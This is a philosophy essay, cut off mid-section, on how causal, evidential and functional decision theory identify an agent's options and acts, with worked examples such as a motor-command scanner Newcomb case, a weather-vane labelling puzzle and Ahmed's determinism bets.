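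If Davidson is right, a causal theorist has fewer events to choose between but must still choose a description. Suppose the light is worth 1 to the agent, her credence that there is a burglar is 0.05, and alerting a burglar would lower her utility by 10. "Flip the switch" has an expected utility of 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and "Alert the burglar" has an expected utility of 1 − 10 = −9. Staying in the dark is worth 0, so she should flip the switch by the first calculation but not by the second. These are two values for one act on Davidson's view, and values for two different acts on Goldman's. On either view she should use the 0.5, because she can be confident that she will flip the switch but not that there is anyone to alert. Schwarz adopts Davidson's way of counting without claiming to settle the dispute, and decision theory doesn't seem to need it settled.

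### The early bus and the late bus

Theorists must also decide how finely to divide the options. Suppose an agent can get to work by walking, which is worth 6 to her, by the early bus, which is worth 10, or by the late bus, which is worth 2. If her options are "walk" and "take a bus", she needs a credence that she will be on the early bus, given that she takes a bus. If it is 0.25, taking a bus is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, and she walks. If we instead treat the two buses as separate options, she takes the early bus, even though her beliefs, her desires and the buses are the same.

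Hedden discusses a similar puzzle about a professor who must accept or decline an invitation to write an article. Accepting and writing it would be best, and accepting but not writing it would be worst. The professor expects not to write it after accepting. The professor should therefore decline if the only options are "accept" and "decline", but should choose "accept and write" if that is also an option. Hedden traces the conflict to theories that allow more than one division of the same options. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, agrees that a theory of options must single out one division, because otherwise it will give contradictory advice.

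For the bus, the right division depends on where the 0.25 comes from. If the early bus is usually full, the agent can go to the stop but can't ensure that she catches that bus, just as she can't ensure that her berry is a blueberry. Going for a bus is then worth 4, and she should walk. If both buses always have seats, the 0.25 is only her forecast of which one she will choose. She can overturn the forecast by choosing the early bus, so she should use the finer division. A third possibility is that she tends to linger over breakfast whatever she has decided. Hedden would then evaluate her present decision to catch the early bus. If that decision has a one in four chance of getting her onto the early bus and otherwise leaves her on the late one, it is worth 4, and again she should walk.

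All three versions have an answer, and the answers differ because her decision can achieve different things. An EDT agent can also safely list a coarse option alongside the finer ones, because its value is a weighted average of theirs and so can never exceed the best of them. The trouble in the bus case comes from leaving "take the early bus" off the list. CDT is less simple. According to Schwarz, the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel argued that a coarse option can sometimes rank highest when one of the finer options it covers does not. Schwarz would avoid this by dropping any option that another option entails.

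### Decisions and movements

Hedden's own theory is that an agent's options are the decisions she can make at that moment. In one of his examples, a hiker named Jane reaches a raging creek. She could in fact ford it, and she would be better off on the other side, but she seriously doubts that she can. If "ford the creek" is an option, its expected utility leaves out the danger, because the current never sweeps Jane away in the cases where she gets across. The expected utility of "decide to ford the creek" includes the danger, since she could decide to ford it and drown. In a more extreme example from Schwarz, someone has a slight fear of being a brain in a vat. If raising her arms were an option, she would have a reason to do it, because supposing that she raises them implies that she isn't in a vat. That is absurd, and it suggests that her option is something she could do even in the vat,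 such as trying or deciding.

A decision can also have effects of its own. Hedden imagines a churchgoer who wants to stay at home but believes that God punishes people who decide to skip church and spares those who oversleep. Suppose we add numbers to the example, so that staying at home is worth 5, going to church 0, and the punishment −100. She thinks that if she stayed at home, there would be only a 2% chance that she had decided to. "Stay at home" is then worth 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 3, more than going to church, while "decide to stay at home" is worth 5 − 100 = −95. The value of 3 is no use to her, because she can't oversleep on purpose.

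Hedden also relies on the principle that agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Suppose Jane could ford her creek but a mental duplicate, facing another creek, could not. If the right advice differed between them, neither could tell which advice applied to her. Hedden thinks that decisions satisfy the principle, because what an agent can decide depends only on her mind.

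Koon argues that if options must be things the agent is able to do, and mental duplicates must have the same options, then no one ever has any options. Any agent could have a mental duplicate who is about to be killed by an unseen bus. Deciding takes some time, so the duplicate can't finish making a decision and therefore has no options. The agent who survives then has none either, and the same reasoning applies to everyone at every moment. Koon concludes that we should keep the requirement that agents be able to take their options and give up the requirement that duplicates have the same ones.

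Hedden anticipated a milder difficulty, in which a demon watches an agent's brain and will strike her down if she is about to make a certain decision. He answered that requirements of rationality don't apply to someone in her position. Koon replies with a case in which a guardian angel would intervene only to stop a person from deciding to jump into a woodchipper. The person has no wish to jump, and spends some savings on lottery tickets instead of investing them. It seems fair to call that foolish, even though the angel ruled out one possible decision.

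The argument from duplicates is convincing, but it shows less than Koon thinks. Koon treats the principle about duplicates as Hedden's only reason for identifying options with decisions. The creek and churchgoer cases give reasons that don't depend on that principle. An agent's options may depend partly on the outside world and still be decisions.

On Koon's theory, an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements that the agent can consciously control, typically one for each muscle or mental faculty, over a short period. Because each combination is as detailed as her control allows, no two of them overlap and there is only one way to list them. The list is enormous, but Koon points out that a full list of possible decisions would be too, and that we often know better how we can move than what we can decide. That may be true, but an agent can also be unsure whether her muscles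 will respond, and then "move my arm" leaves out the possibility of failure just as "ford the creek" did.

Schwarz thinks that Hedden is nearly right, but that ordinary descriptions of decisions aren't detailed enough. A skilled marksman adjusting to the wind in effect chooses between thousands of slightly different postures. "Decide to hit the target" covers all of them, and the marksman couldn't name the joint angles that distinguish them. Schwarz therefore thinks an agent's choice consists in a *control state*, an internal state that her beliefs and desires produce and that directs her behaviour, like a robot's command to its motors. Each control state has its own tag in the agent's probability function, and these tags are her options. A tag doesn't describe anything, so she can be certain which one she has chosen without being certain of any fact about the world. She learns from experience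 what usually follows each tag. Given a certain tag, a robot might assign probability 0.8 to moving left and 0.2 to staying put, and lower the 0.8 when the floor is slippery.

This seems the best of the three theories, because it allows for failure, as Hedden's does, and distinguishes options as finely as Koon's. It gives an agent who wants to avoid being a brain in a vat no reason to raise her arms, since she could choose the same tag in the vat. *Options as mentalia* (2026) also treats options as mental, as representations of courses of behaviour that the agent thinks feasible for herself. That helps explain why someone who can imagine becoming a doctor may never consider it. But a representation of taking one box is not a command to the hand or a movement of the hand, so this account leaves open which event we should suppose to be different.

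### A scanner between the command and the hand

The choice between inner and outer events matters when something the agent cares about depends on an early event in the chain but not on a later one. We can show this with a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent sits in front of the usual two boxes, with $1,000 in the transparent one and nothing yet in the opaque one. When she decides, a motor command leaves her brain on its way to her hand. A scanner reads the command with 99% accuracy. A machine then puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the reading is "one box" and does nothing if it is "both boxes". All this happens before her hand moves. She can't cancel the command, and her hand always carries it out.

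If the command is her act, the contents of the opaque box are one of its effects, so a CDT agent doesn't hold them fixed. With the same accuracy and prizes as before, she values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, so she takes one box.

Now suppose her act is the movement of her hand. The machine has finished by then, so the movement cannot affect the contents of the boxes, and she holds them fixed. As in the original problem, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both boxes.

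| Theory | If the command is the act | If the hand movement is the act |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | One box, by $979,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
| EDT | One box, by $979,000 | One box, by $979,000 |

An EDT agent takes one box whether her act is the command or the movement of her hand, because the two are equally good evidence about the scan.

The scanner has some basis in real experiments. Scientific American's *How Free Is Your Will?* describes recordings of neurons in patients who pressed a button when they felt the urge. Researchers could predict the decision and its timing with over 80% accuracy seven-tenths of a second before patients said they had felt the urge. An 80% accurate scanner would be good enough for this example, since one-boxing would be worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But the researchers predicted whether and when people would move, not which of two things they would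 take.

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) separates the decision from the action in a similar way and argues that CDT agents should one-box even in the original problem. His clearest case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scan checks your intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you actually drink. If drinking is your act, it only makes you ill, because the scan is already over. But if the causal model includes the decision as a separate event before midnight, the decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. A CDT agent who evaluates that decision will decide to drink, and then drink.

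Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way, with the agent's decision causing both the prediction and her taking one box. This requires her to have decided before the predictor studied her. Spohn suggests she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, even if she had never thought about it. He admits this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. Such a commitment is hard to see as something she chooses when she stands in front of the boxes. The scanner case avoids this difficulty because the agent deliberates and decides in the ordinary way before the scanner reads anything.

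### How far the problem reaches for CDT

CDT therefore has an act-identification problem. Two events have some claim to be the act, and they lead to opposite choices, with nearly a million dollars at stake. A critic who rejects FDT because it can't be applied without a further theory has to admit that CDT needs one in this case too.

But the causal theorist has few candidates, provided she rules out gerrymandered act variables, which bundle a movement with unrelated facts. The candidates lie on a single causal chain, from the agent's deliberation through the command to the movement of her hand, and physics fixes their order. However many events we add to the chain, such as impulses in the wrist or contractions in the fingers, CDT still gives only two rankings in this case, one if the act comes before the scan and one if it comes after.

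Counting a later event on the chain as the act, instead of an earlier one, can change the ranking of the options only under two conditions. Something the agent values may depend on the earlier event by a route that bypasses the later one, as the money does here. Or the earlier event may occur without the later one, as when Jane decides to ford the creek and fails. Most choices meet neither condition. In the choice between tea and coffee, for example, the options have the same values whichever event counts as the act.

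A causal theorist also has a good reason to treat the command as the act in the scanner case. The argument for two-boxing in the original problem relies on there being a time when the contents of the box are settled and the agent can still choose, which is when the friend who has looked inside could advise her. The scanner case has no such time, because the machine can't read the command until it leaves her brain, and by then she has already chosen. Her hand could move differently after the same command only if a nerve misfired, which she can't choose to make happen.

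Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, offers a test that gives the same result. Roughly, a fact is causally downstream of an agent's decision if it results, directly or indirectly, from her forming the intention to do what she does, or from her not forming an intention to do something else. When she evaluates her options, she should hold fixed only the facts that her decision doesn't affect. She should therefore hold fixed the contents of the opaque box in the original problem, where the prediction came first, but not in the scanner case, where her intention led to the command that the scanner read. Kment proposes the test as part of a rival to standard CDT, but a causal theorist could adopt it without the rest.

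Someone who accepts Koon's outward options could still take one box. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, to suppose an act subjunctively is to imagine a world that closely resembles the actual one "up to the relevant time" and then departs from it just enough for the act to occur. If the relevant time is when the agent still has a choice, the departure comes before the command, so the scan changes too. We can then describe her option as a movement of her hand and still let the contents of the box vary. A theory of options needs to settle when she has her options, and Koon's definition already refers to a time after which her movements are under her control.

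Some harder cases remain. Schwarz notes that human movement seems to involve a hierarchy of control systems, but idealises by treating the final motor command as the output of the choice. Suppose the scanner read the brain after the agent's decision but before the final command. On Hedden's theory the decision is the option, so a CDT agent should take one box, whereas on Schwarz's she should apparently take both. If there is also no sharp point at which deliberation ends and a decision begins, a scanner could read the brain during the unclear period, and there might be no fact about what CDT recommends. The parity reply is right about such a case, but the case arises only if someone builds a device that works within a fraction of a second.

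### The same question for FDT

An FDT agent in the scanner case doesn't need to know whether her act is the command or the movement of her hand. She supposes that her decision function outputs "one-box", and the command, the scan, the contents of the box and the movement all change accordingly, so she takes one box. Moving the scanner to another point between the function's output and her hand doesn't change her choice, so on this point FDT does better than CDT.

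Her difficulty comes earlier, when she has to specify which function she is computing and what its inputs and outputs are. Deciding which outputs to list is the same problem as deciding how to list the buses. If the outputs are "walk" and "take a bus", she walks, but if they include "take the early bus", she takes the early bus. She can solve this problem as CDT and EDT agents do, by asking what her present decision can achieve.

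Theories of options help her less with the inputs. Suppose that in the twin dilemma the agent's room is blue, her twin's is green, and neither cares about the colour. If the input to her function includes only the rules and the payoffs, the twins compute the same function on the same input, and she cooperates as before. But she also sees the colour of her room, so we could count it as part of the input. The twins then compute the same function on different inputs, and its output for a blue room is a different mathematical fact from its output for a green one. If she changes only her own output and holds her twin's fixed, she defects, as a CDT agent does.

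Yudkowsky and Soares would surely want her to cooperate, and a defender of FDT can explain why. The twins' reasoning ignores the colour, so their outputs vary together, and subjunctive dependence includes more than exact duplication. But when she supposes that one output of her function is different, she needs to know which other outputs to change with it. A mathematical function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, so she can't work this out from the function alone. She also needs to know something about how the outputs are produced, or to have a theory of counterpossibles that supplies the answer.

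She can also describe the function more or less broadly. It might be a rule for prisoner's dilemmas, a rule for every choice about money, or everything that leads from what she perceives to what she does. A twin with different tastes in music could share her rule for prisoner's dilemmas but not the broadest function. If she identifies herself with the broadest function, almost nothing else computes it, so FDT comes close to CDT. If she identifies herself with a very narrow one, such as the function that always outputs "cooperate" when both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, many simple devices may compute it too.

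Once she has chosen a function, she still has to find the other places where something computes it, including any simulations that may be the agent. CDT's candidates lie on one chain through the agent's body, which someone with good enough instruments could trace. FDT's candidates need not be causally connected to her or to one another. In the scanner case, CDT's ranking depends on where the act is because a machine links the command to the money. In the weather-vane case, FDT's ranking reversed when we changed a label, although nothing linked the agent to the vane.

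## What the causal theory lets vary with the act

In the weather-vane case, a CDT agent values tea at 55 and coffee at 58 however we label north, but an FDT agent's choice of drink depends on the label. The agents differ because they work out in different ways what else to change when they suppose that they drink the tea.

### Why the label makes no difference

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, states the relevant part of CDT as a constraint on supposing. If an agent is certain that a state of the world is causally independent of her options, supposing an option must not change her credence in that state. So the agent's credence that the vane points north stays at one half. Fusco illustrates the difference from EDT with a watch. If I learn that I own a Rolex, I should become more confident that I am rich, because most people who buy them are rich. But if I bring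 it about that I own one, I make myself poorer. A CDT agent evaluates her options in the second way.

The constraint applies to the future as well as the past. In a lottery case that Kment discusses, you turn down ticket 17 and then watch 17 win. It seems true that you would have won if you had bought the ticket, which presupposes that 17 would still have come up. But if the company had used a second, identical machine for the draw, 17 might not have come up. We hold the result fixed when we imagine you buying the ticket but let it vary when we imagine the other machine, apparently because the machine helped to cause the result and your purchase would not have. Likewise, if the vane swings round only after the agent has finished her drink, she still holds its direction fixed.

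She could be mistaken about the vane. Perhaps steam from the coffee moves it. An experimenter could check by tossing a coin each morning to decide which drink she gets, and recording which way the vane points. If it points north as often on tea mornings as on coffee mornings, the drink doesn't affect how often the vane points north. Nobody needs to know what the directions stand for to run this experiment.

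Causal theorists disagree about whether an agent should consider what her act would cause or what would happen if she did it. Kment describes a case where these differ. You and Mary each have a button, and the world will improve tomorrow if either of you presses today. Mary is certain to press hers later this evening. If you press first, you cause the improvement, so a rule that counts only the effects of your act favours pressing. But the world will improve whatever you do, so if you don't care who causes it, you have no reason to press. The versions of CDT that matter here give this better answer because they compare what would happen.

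### A variable that mixes the drink with the weather

A defender of the parity reply can challenge the coin-tossing experiment's assumption that the drink and the vane are the right things to record. Let A be 1 if the agent drinks coffee and 0 if she drinks tea, and let W be 1 if the vane points north and 0 if it points south. Let A′ be 1 if A and W differ and 0 if they match. Suppose she is drinking coffee and the vane points north, so A′ is 0. If A′ had been 1, she might have drunk tea with the vane still pointing north, which is worth 5 + 100 = 105 to her, or she might have drunk coffee with the vane pointing south, which is worth 8. Setting A′ to 1 doesn't determine whether the drink or the vane changes.

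Medical researchers face the same difficulty with total cholesterol, an example that *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* takes from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, HDL and LDL. In the example, HDL lowers the risk of heart disease and LDL raises it. Adding 20 units of either kind would raise a patient's total from 180 to 200, but adding LDL would harm the patient and adding HDL would help. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on the heart, and Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. The ambiguity remains even if the study has no random error and no hidden common causes, because it comes from treating total cholesterol as a cause.

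Causal claims therefore need suitable variables, and physics doesn't provide a list of them. The philosopher Woodward observes that many methods of causal inference, and many philosophical treatments of causation, give different results for the same system when we describe it with different variables. Woodward thinks some choices of variables are better than others and defends several criteria for choosing. According to *A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward regards this as a scientific problem that goes beyond asking which predicates are gerrymandered. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, is less hopeful. Franklin-Hall criticises the account on which a good causal explanation tells us what would change under interventions, arguing that it doesn't effectively constrain the choice of variables and so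 can't show why the abstract explanations of biology or economics are sometimes the best ones. But a CDT agent needs to know what to expect from each drink, not which explanation is best.

This makes the variable for the act itself fairly easy to choose, because she must be able to set it by deciding. She can decide to have coffee, but she can't decide that her drink and the vane will differ unless she can see the vane. Similarly, "take a bus" was a poor option because it left open which bus she would catch when she could choose between them.

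A′ causes more problems when it is among the facts held fixed. Suppose the agent describes her situation using A and A′, without mentioning the vane. She loses no information, because any two of the three variables determine the third. But if she holds A′ fixed while supposing that she chooses a different drink, the vane has to turn round too.

This matters if, for example, the chance of north is 0.3 and she is 90% confident that she will have coffee. Her credence that the drink and the vane differ is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

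| What she holds fixed | Value of tea | Value of coffee | What she drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction of the vane | 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 35 | 8 + 0.3 × 100 = 38 | Coffee |
| Whether drink and vane differ | 0.66 × 105 + 0.34 × 5 = 71 | 0.66 × 8 + 0.34 × 108 = 42 | Tea |

Redescribing the same physical facts and credences has reversed the ranking of two physical acts, which is the kind of result the parity reply requires.

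A causal theorist can answer it, though, by going back to the experiment. With these numbers, the vane would point north on 30% of mornings whichever drink the coin selected. The drink and the vane would differ on 70% of coffee mornings but only 30% of tea mornings. So the drink affects whether they differ, and someone who holds A′ fixed holds fixed something her act affects, which CDT forbids.

Sometimes the experiment can't distinguish the two descriptions. If the vane is as likely to point north as south, the drink and the vane differ on half the mornings with either drink, and the record fits both descriptions. Holding A′ fixed then gives 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × 5 = 55 for tea and 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 108 = 58 for coffee, which are the original values. To calculate an option's expected utility, a CDT agent needs only the probability of each outcome supposing that she takes it, and an experiment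 on the option would measure those probabilities. Two descriptions that assign the same probabilities therefore give her the same ranking.

By contrast, both labels on the vane fit everything it does and everything it would do if someone interfered with it or with the agent, but they lead an FDT agent to opposite choices.

A more general worry lies behind A′. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) starts from Spirtes's result that two sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well, with a rule for translating each set into the other. ("Grue" is Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.) This suggests that neither set is the correct one. Eberhardt then asks how far we could choose between such sets based on which interventions are possible, or by preferring simpler systems.

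Scientists may have to accept some freedom in how they describe a case, but the agent has less of it. Changing only the drink means swapping the cups in one description, and both swapping the cups and turning the vane round in the other. She can swap the cups by moving her arm, but she has no way to turn the vane as well, however we describe the case. One might add that A′ is a less natural variable than A, and defenders of FDT may want to give the same answer about their labels.

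### Could the act change without the decision function?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT's suppositions are faulty for another reason. They imagine meeting a CDT agent as she walks away with $1,000 from a perfect predictor. When they ask what would have happened if she had taken only one box, she answers that she would have left with nothing, because the opaque box was empty. She is describing a scenario in which a predictor she knows to be perfect made a mistake. In general, they say, a CDT agent imagines her act changing while everything else that runs the same decision procedure stays the same.

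In the draft that Schwarz refereed, they put this more strongly, writing that causal theorists imagine the act changing "while holding fixed the behavior of the agent's decision function". If an agent's decision function outputs "both boxes" and her body reliably carries out its output, she can't take only one box. CDT would then depend on impossible suppositions, as FDT does, so nobody could prefer CDT on the grounds that it avoids them.

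*On Functional Decision Theory* disputes the claim that causal decision theory holds the output of your decision function fixed when it varies your act. Schwarz points out that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we naturally imagine your decision function outputting one-boxing, not outputting two-boxing while you, in full control of your body, somehow take one box anyway. On Lewis's account, for example, the imagined world could match ours until shortly before the choice, when a few neurons fire differently and the agent decides to take one box. The prediction stays the same because the predictor made it earlier, and the imagined world is internally consistent.

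A function can't give a different output for the same input, so if the agent decides differently on the same information, her brain must be computing a different function in the imagined world. This is not an objection to CDT. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek distinguishes two readings of "the agent's algorithm". It can mean the particular function she actually uses, or whichever function she uses in the scenario we are considering. A different output requires false mathematics only on the first reading.

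Kocurek draws this distinction to defend FDT. An FDT agent can suppose that her algorithm, whichever it is, favours one-boxing. That supposition is possible, and arguably she still one-boxes. She needs the first reading only if she is certain which function she uses and would remain certain whatever its output. Few people are that certain, though a program that can read its own code might be. If this works, FDT avoids much of its trouble with counterpossibles. The agent would still have to know whether the predictor's machine computes her algorithm too, so the distinction doesn't help with the weather vane.

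Schwarz's reply doesn't remove the other oddity, that the CDT agent imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake. But this is a contradiction only if "perfect" means that the predictor *could not* have been wrong. A predictor that has never been wrong could still have been, just as a thermometer that has never given a false reading could have given one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think the oddity leads to terrible choices. In their example, Death has perfectly predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. She values survival at $1,000,000, and for $1 she can buy a truly random coin. Tossing it to choose the city would give her a 50% chance of survival. If she follows CDT, she declines. She holds Death's location fixed, so whatever her credences about it, at least one city seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival without the coin. Yet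 she also believes that Death will be wherever she decides to go. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational", and it does look bad, although Schwarz says that most causal theorists reject such supposed counterexamples. Either way, they are objecting to what CDT recommends and not claiming that it fails to recommend anything.

### If the act had been different, would the past or the laws?

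If the laws of nature are deterministic and the agent takes both boxes, then to imagine her taking one box we have to change either the past or the laws.

To defend FDT against the charge that its followers think they can control mathematics, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a deterministic agent can take only one act, just as a function can give only one output for a given input. They argue that any principled objection to saying that an FDT agent controls her function's output would apply equally to a deterministic CDT agent and her act. This is a fair point about control, but it isn't enough for the parity reply, because someone could accept that both agents have control, or that both lack it, and still ask what makes the weather vane an instance.

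Causal theorists have two main ways to imagine the agent acting differently. Lewis keeps the past the same until just before the act and allows a small violation of the actual laws, often called a small miracle. Others keep the laws and let the past differ, perhaps only very slightly, all the way back. In most decisions it doesn't matter which we use. Even if the past would have been slightly different, the agent has no reason to expect a north wind with one drink more than with the other, so coffee is still the better choice.

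Arif Ahmed has devised bets in which it does matter. In one, which Kment describes, an agent can raise her arm or keep it down. Her payoff depends on whether N is true, where N is the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws, guarantees that she will keep her arm down. She is certain that determinism is true.

| | N is true | N is false |
|---|---|---|
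| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

If she raises her arm, then N was false and she loses $1, whereas if she keeps it down, N was true and she wins $1. It seems obvious that she should keep it down. But on Lewis's account, N concerns yesterday and the actual laws, and she can affect neither. If her credence in N is p, she values raising her arm at 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 and keeping it down at p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10, so raising it is worth $9 more to her, whatever p is.

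If we let the past differ instead, then when she supposes that she raises her arm, she supposes a slightly different yesterday from which the laws lead to her raising it. N is then false, so raising her arm is worth −$1, while keeping it down is worth $1. Two respectable versions of CDT therefore recommend opposite acts to the same agent with the same evidence. A critic who faults FDT for such disagreement should accept that CDT has it too.

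Letting the past vary does not by itself solve the problem for causal theorists. Kment changes the bet so that the payoffs depend on whether the laws, whatever they are, guarantee that the agent will keep her arm down given the state the universe was *actually* in yesterday. We now hold the laws fixed, and the word "actually" makes the proposition about yesterday's real state even when we imagine a different one. Her act therefore makes no difference to whether the proposition is true, and raising her arm is again better by $9.

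Kment answers by extending the rule that an agent should hold fixed whatever her decision doesn't affect, adding that she should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. In the first bet, she is certain that raising her arm is incompatible with N, so she values raising it at −$1 and keeping it down at $1. More generally, she should calculate as an EDT agent does if she is sure that facts beyond her influence determine her act, and as a CDT agent does if she is sure that they don't. If she is unsure, she should take a weighted average of the two.

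This gives sensible advice about the bets, but it has drawbacks. If she is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct prediction in Newcomb's problem, she values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. She therefore takes one box, which most causal theorists will dislike. Kment also has to distinguish facts that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Under determinism, the laws and yesterday's state together imply everything that happens, and so do the laws and tomorrow's state. Only the first pair counts as unaffected by her decision, because tomorrow's state may include the decision's effects. Here too it matters how we describe a fact, but the relevant difference is whether the description concerns the time before or after her decision.

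### One way of supposing for two bets

Adam Elga has turned Ahmed's cases into a proof, which Fusco sets out and answers. Let D be a deterministic theory of the laws that the agent is highly confident in. Let H be the proposition that the distant past was such that, if D is true, she raises her hand. The agent considers two decision problems. In the first, raising her hand is a bet that D is true and keeping it down is a bet that D is false, with the same prize for each. Since she is confident in D, she should raise it. The second is a version of Newcomb's problem. She gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and a further $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. A causal theorist will say that she should keep it down, because she can't affect the past.

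For the proof, Elga assumes that however we suppose an act, we give zero probability to two kinds of scenario that D rules out: those in which D and H are both true and the agent keeps her hand down, and those in which D is true, H is false and she raises it.

1. To prefer raising her hand in the first problem, she must think D more probable, supposing she raises it, than not-D is, supposing she keeps it down.
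2. Supposing that she raises it, D can be true only if H is. So H is at least as probable as D.
3. Supposing that she keeps it down, H can be true only if D is false. So H is at most as probable as not-D.
4. H is therefore more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she keeps it down. If the million is large enough compared with the thousand, she should raise it in the second problem too.

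Suppose, for instance, that D has a probability of 0.9 both when she supposes raising her hand and when she supposes keeping it down. Then H is at least 0.8 more probable if she raises it, which is worth at least $800,000 to her, far more than the extra $1,000. No single way of supposing can give the causal theorist both of the answers she wants.

Fusco accepts the proof but denies that an agent must have the same credences in both problems when she finally acts. A CDT agent's credences can change as she deliberates. As she becomes more confident that she will do something, she also becomes more confident that a good predictor foresaw it, and Fusco treats the laws as such a predictor.

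In one example, someone in Hoboken starts out 75% confident that a very accurate predictor expected her to stay there rather than go to Secaucus. The predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go. At first, staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75, so she leans towards staying. That makes her more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and she stays. In a Newcomb problem with the same two destinations, she gets $20 if the predictor expected her to stay, and another $5 if she goes. Going gets her $5 more whatever the predictor expected, so she goes, and on the way she becomes more confident that the predictor expected her to go. She starts both problems with the same credences and acts differently, but she never uses a single set of credences to justify both acts.

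This answer works well for Elga's pair of problems. It wouldn't help someone who applies Lewis's account to Ahmed's first bet, because raising her arm is $9 ahead at every credence in N. She would have to change how she supposes acts, as Kment proposes, or accept the strange advice.

### Physics as mathematics

Defenders of FDT have also tried to show that CDT can't avoid impossible suppositions. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski argued that physics is mathematics, so supposing that a physical event were different ultimately means supposing that a mathematical fact were different. Demski appealed to the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that the universe is a mathematical structure. It would be odd if a causal theorist had to reject this hypothesis, or couldn't make decisions once she accepted it. So she should be able to reason about what would follow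 if some mathematical fact were different, which critics say FDT's followers can't yet do.

Another commenter replied that physicists can often describe the world as a dynamical system, meaning a set of possible states and a rule for getting from one state to the next. We can then ask what would happen if the system were suddenly in a different state. The commenter admitted that such a change breaks physical law, which causes its own difficulties, but held that the question is well defined.

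A simple clock shows why. Its hand moves forward one hour at each step, so if it starts at 3, it will be at 5 after two steps and 7 after four. If it had instead been at 9 after two steps, it would have been at 11 after four. To work this out, we break the clock's rule once, by moving the hand from 5 to 9, and then apply the rule as usual. Although the whole system is mathematical, we never have to suppose that 3 + 2 is 9 or use any other false arithmetic.

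Demski agreed and withdrew the argument, adding that it takes more than "physics is math" to show that these impossible suppositions matter. A better argument may exist, but nobody in the exchange gave one.

The commenter's reply assumes that we can already tell which states of a dynamical system contain an agent taking one box, which helps the parity reply. We need to interpret the states this way to use the system in a decision, and doing so requires identifying the act. An FDT agent has to identify the act for every possible instance as well as for herself.

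### Which of these problems are about implementation

If an FDT agent had a complete and correct list of what computes what, she could look up the weather vane and choose her drink. A CDT agent facing Ahmed's bet would learn nothing useful from the list, because the bet concerns her arm, yesterday and the laws, and she would still not know whether to imagine a different past or a small miracle. The list wouldn't help with Elga's two problems either, or with the perfect predictor, since she already holds the prediction fixed whether or not the predictor runs her function. These problems about counterfactuals show that CDT can leave an agent without settled advice, but for different reasons from FDT.

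The variable A′ comes closer to the implementation problem, because we reversed CDT's ranking just by redescribing the same facts. But the second description was wrong about what her drink affects, as the coin-tossing experiment would have shown. The motor-scanner case does raise a problem of identifying the act, of the same kind as FDT's, though for CDT the problem is confined to one body.

FDT agents also face many of CDT's problems. Subjunctive dependence includes causal dependence, so an FDT agent has to work out what her body's movements would cause, and she needs suitable variables to do it. If her brain is deterministic, she also has to decide what happens to the past and the laws when she imagines her function giving a different output. A defender of FDT therefore can't offset the problem of labels by pointing to these difficulties in CDT.

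## What the evidential theory takes from the agent's credences

An EDT agent can settle Ahmed's first bet without choosing between a different past and a small miracle. She expects to win $1 if she keeps her arm down and to lose $1 if she raises it, so she keeps it down. Kment takes Ahmed's examples to support EDT. The agent asks only what to expect given each act, not what would have been so if she had acted otherwise. So if EDT has a problem like FDT's, it must lie in the credences behind that expectation or in what she takes her act to be.

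### A label that always matches the drink

In the weather-vane case, an EDT agent values tea at 55 and coffee at 58 under either label, because her credence that the vane points north is 0.5 given either drink. But EDT agents care about correlations, and we can fit a label after the fact so that it correlates perfectly with anything.

Suppose we wait until the agent has finished her drink, then call the vane's direction its "coffee state" if she had coffee and its "tea state" if she had tea. By this definition, her credence that the vane is in its coffee state is 1 given coffee and 0 given tea, which is a perfect correlation. But the extra 100 depends on whether the vane points north, and the coffee state is as likely to be south as north. Coffee together with the coffee state is still worth 0.5 × 108 + 0.5 × 8 = 58.

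This holds for any label because, as *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains, Jeffrey's theory gives an option the same value however we divide the possibilities into states. That value is the average of the option's values in combination with each state, weighted by the agent's credence in that state given the option.

We can check this with the variable A′, which records whether the drink and the vane differ. Suppose again that the chance of north is 0.3. Given tea, they differ if the vane points north, so the agent's credence that they differ is 0.3 given tea and 0.7 given coffee. Tea is worth 0.3 × 105 + 0.7 × 5 = 35 and coffee is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 108 = 38, the same values we get from the vane's direction. A CDT agent who held A′ fixed would choose tea, and to see that this is a mistake she needs to know what her drink affects. An EDT agent can't make this mistake because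 she holds nothing fixed.

### How alike the twin has to be

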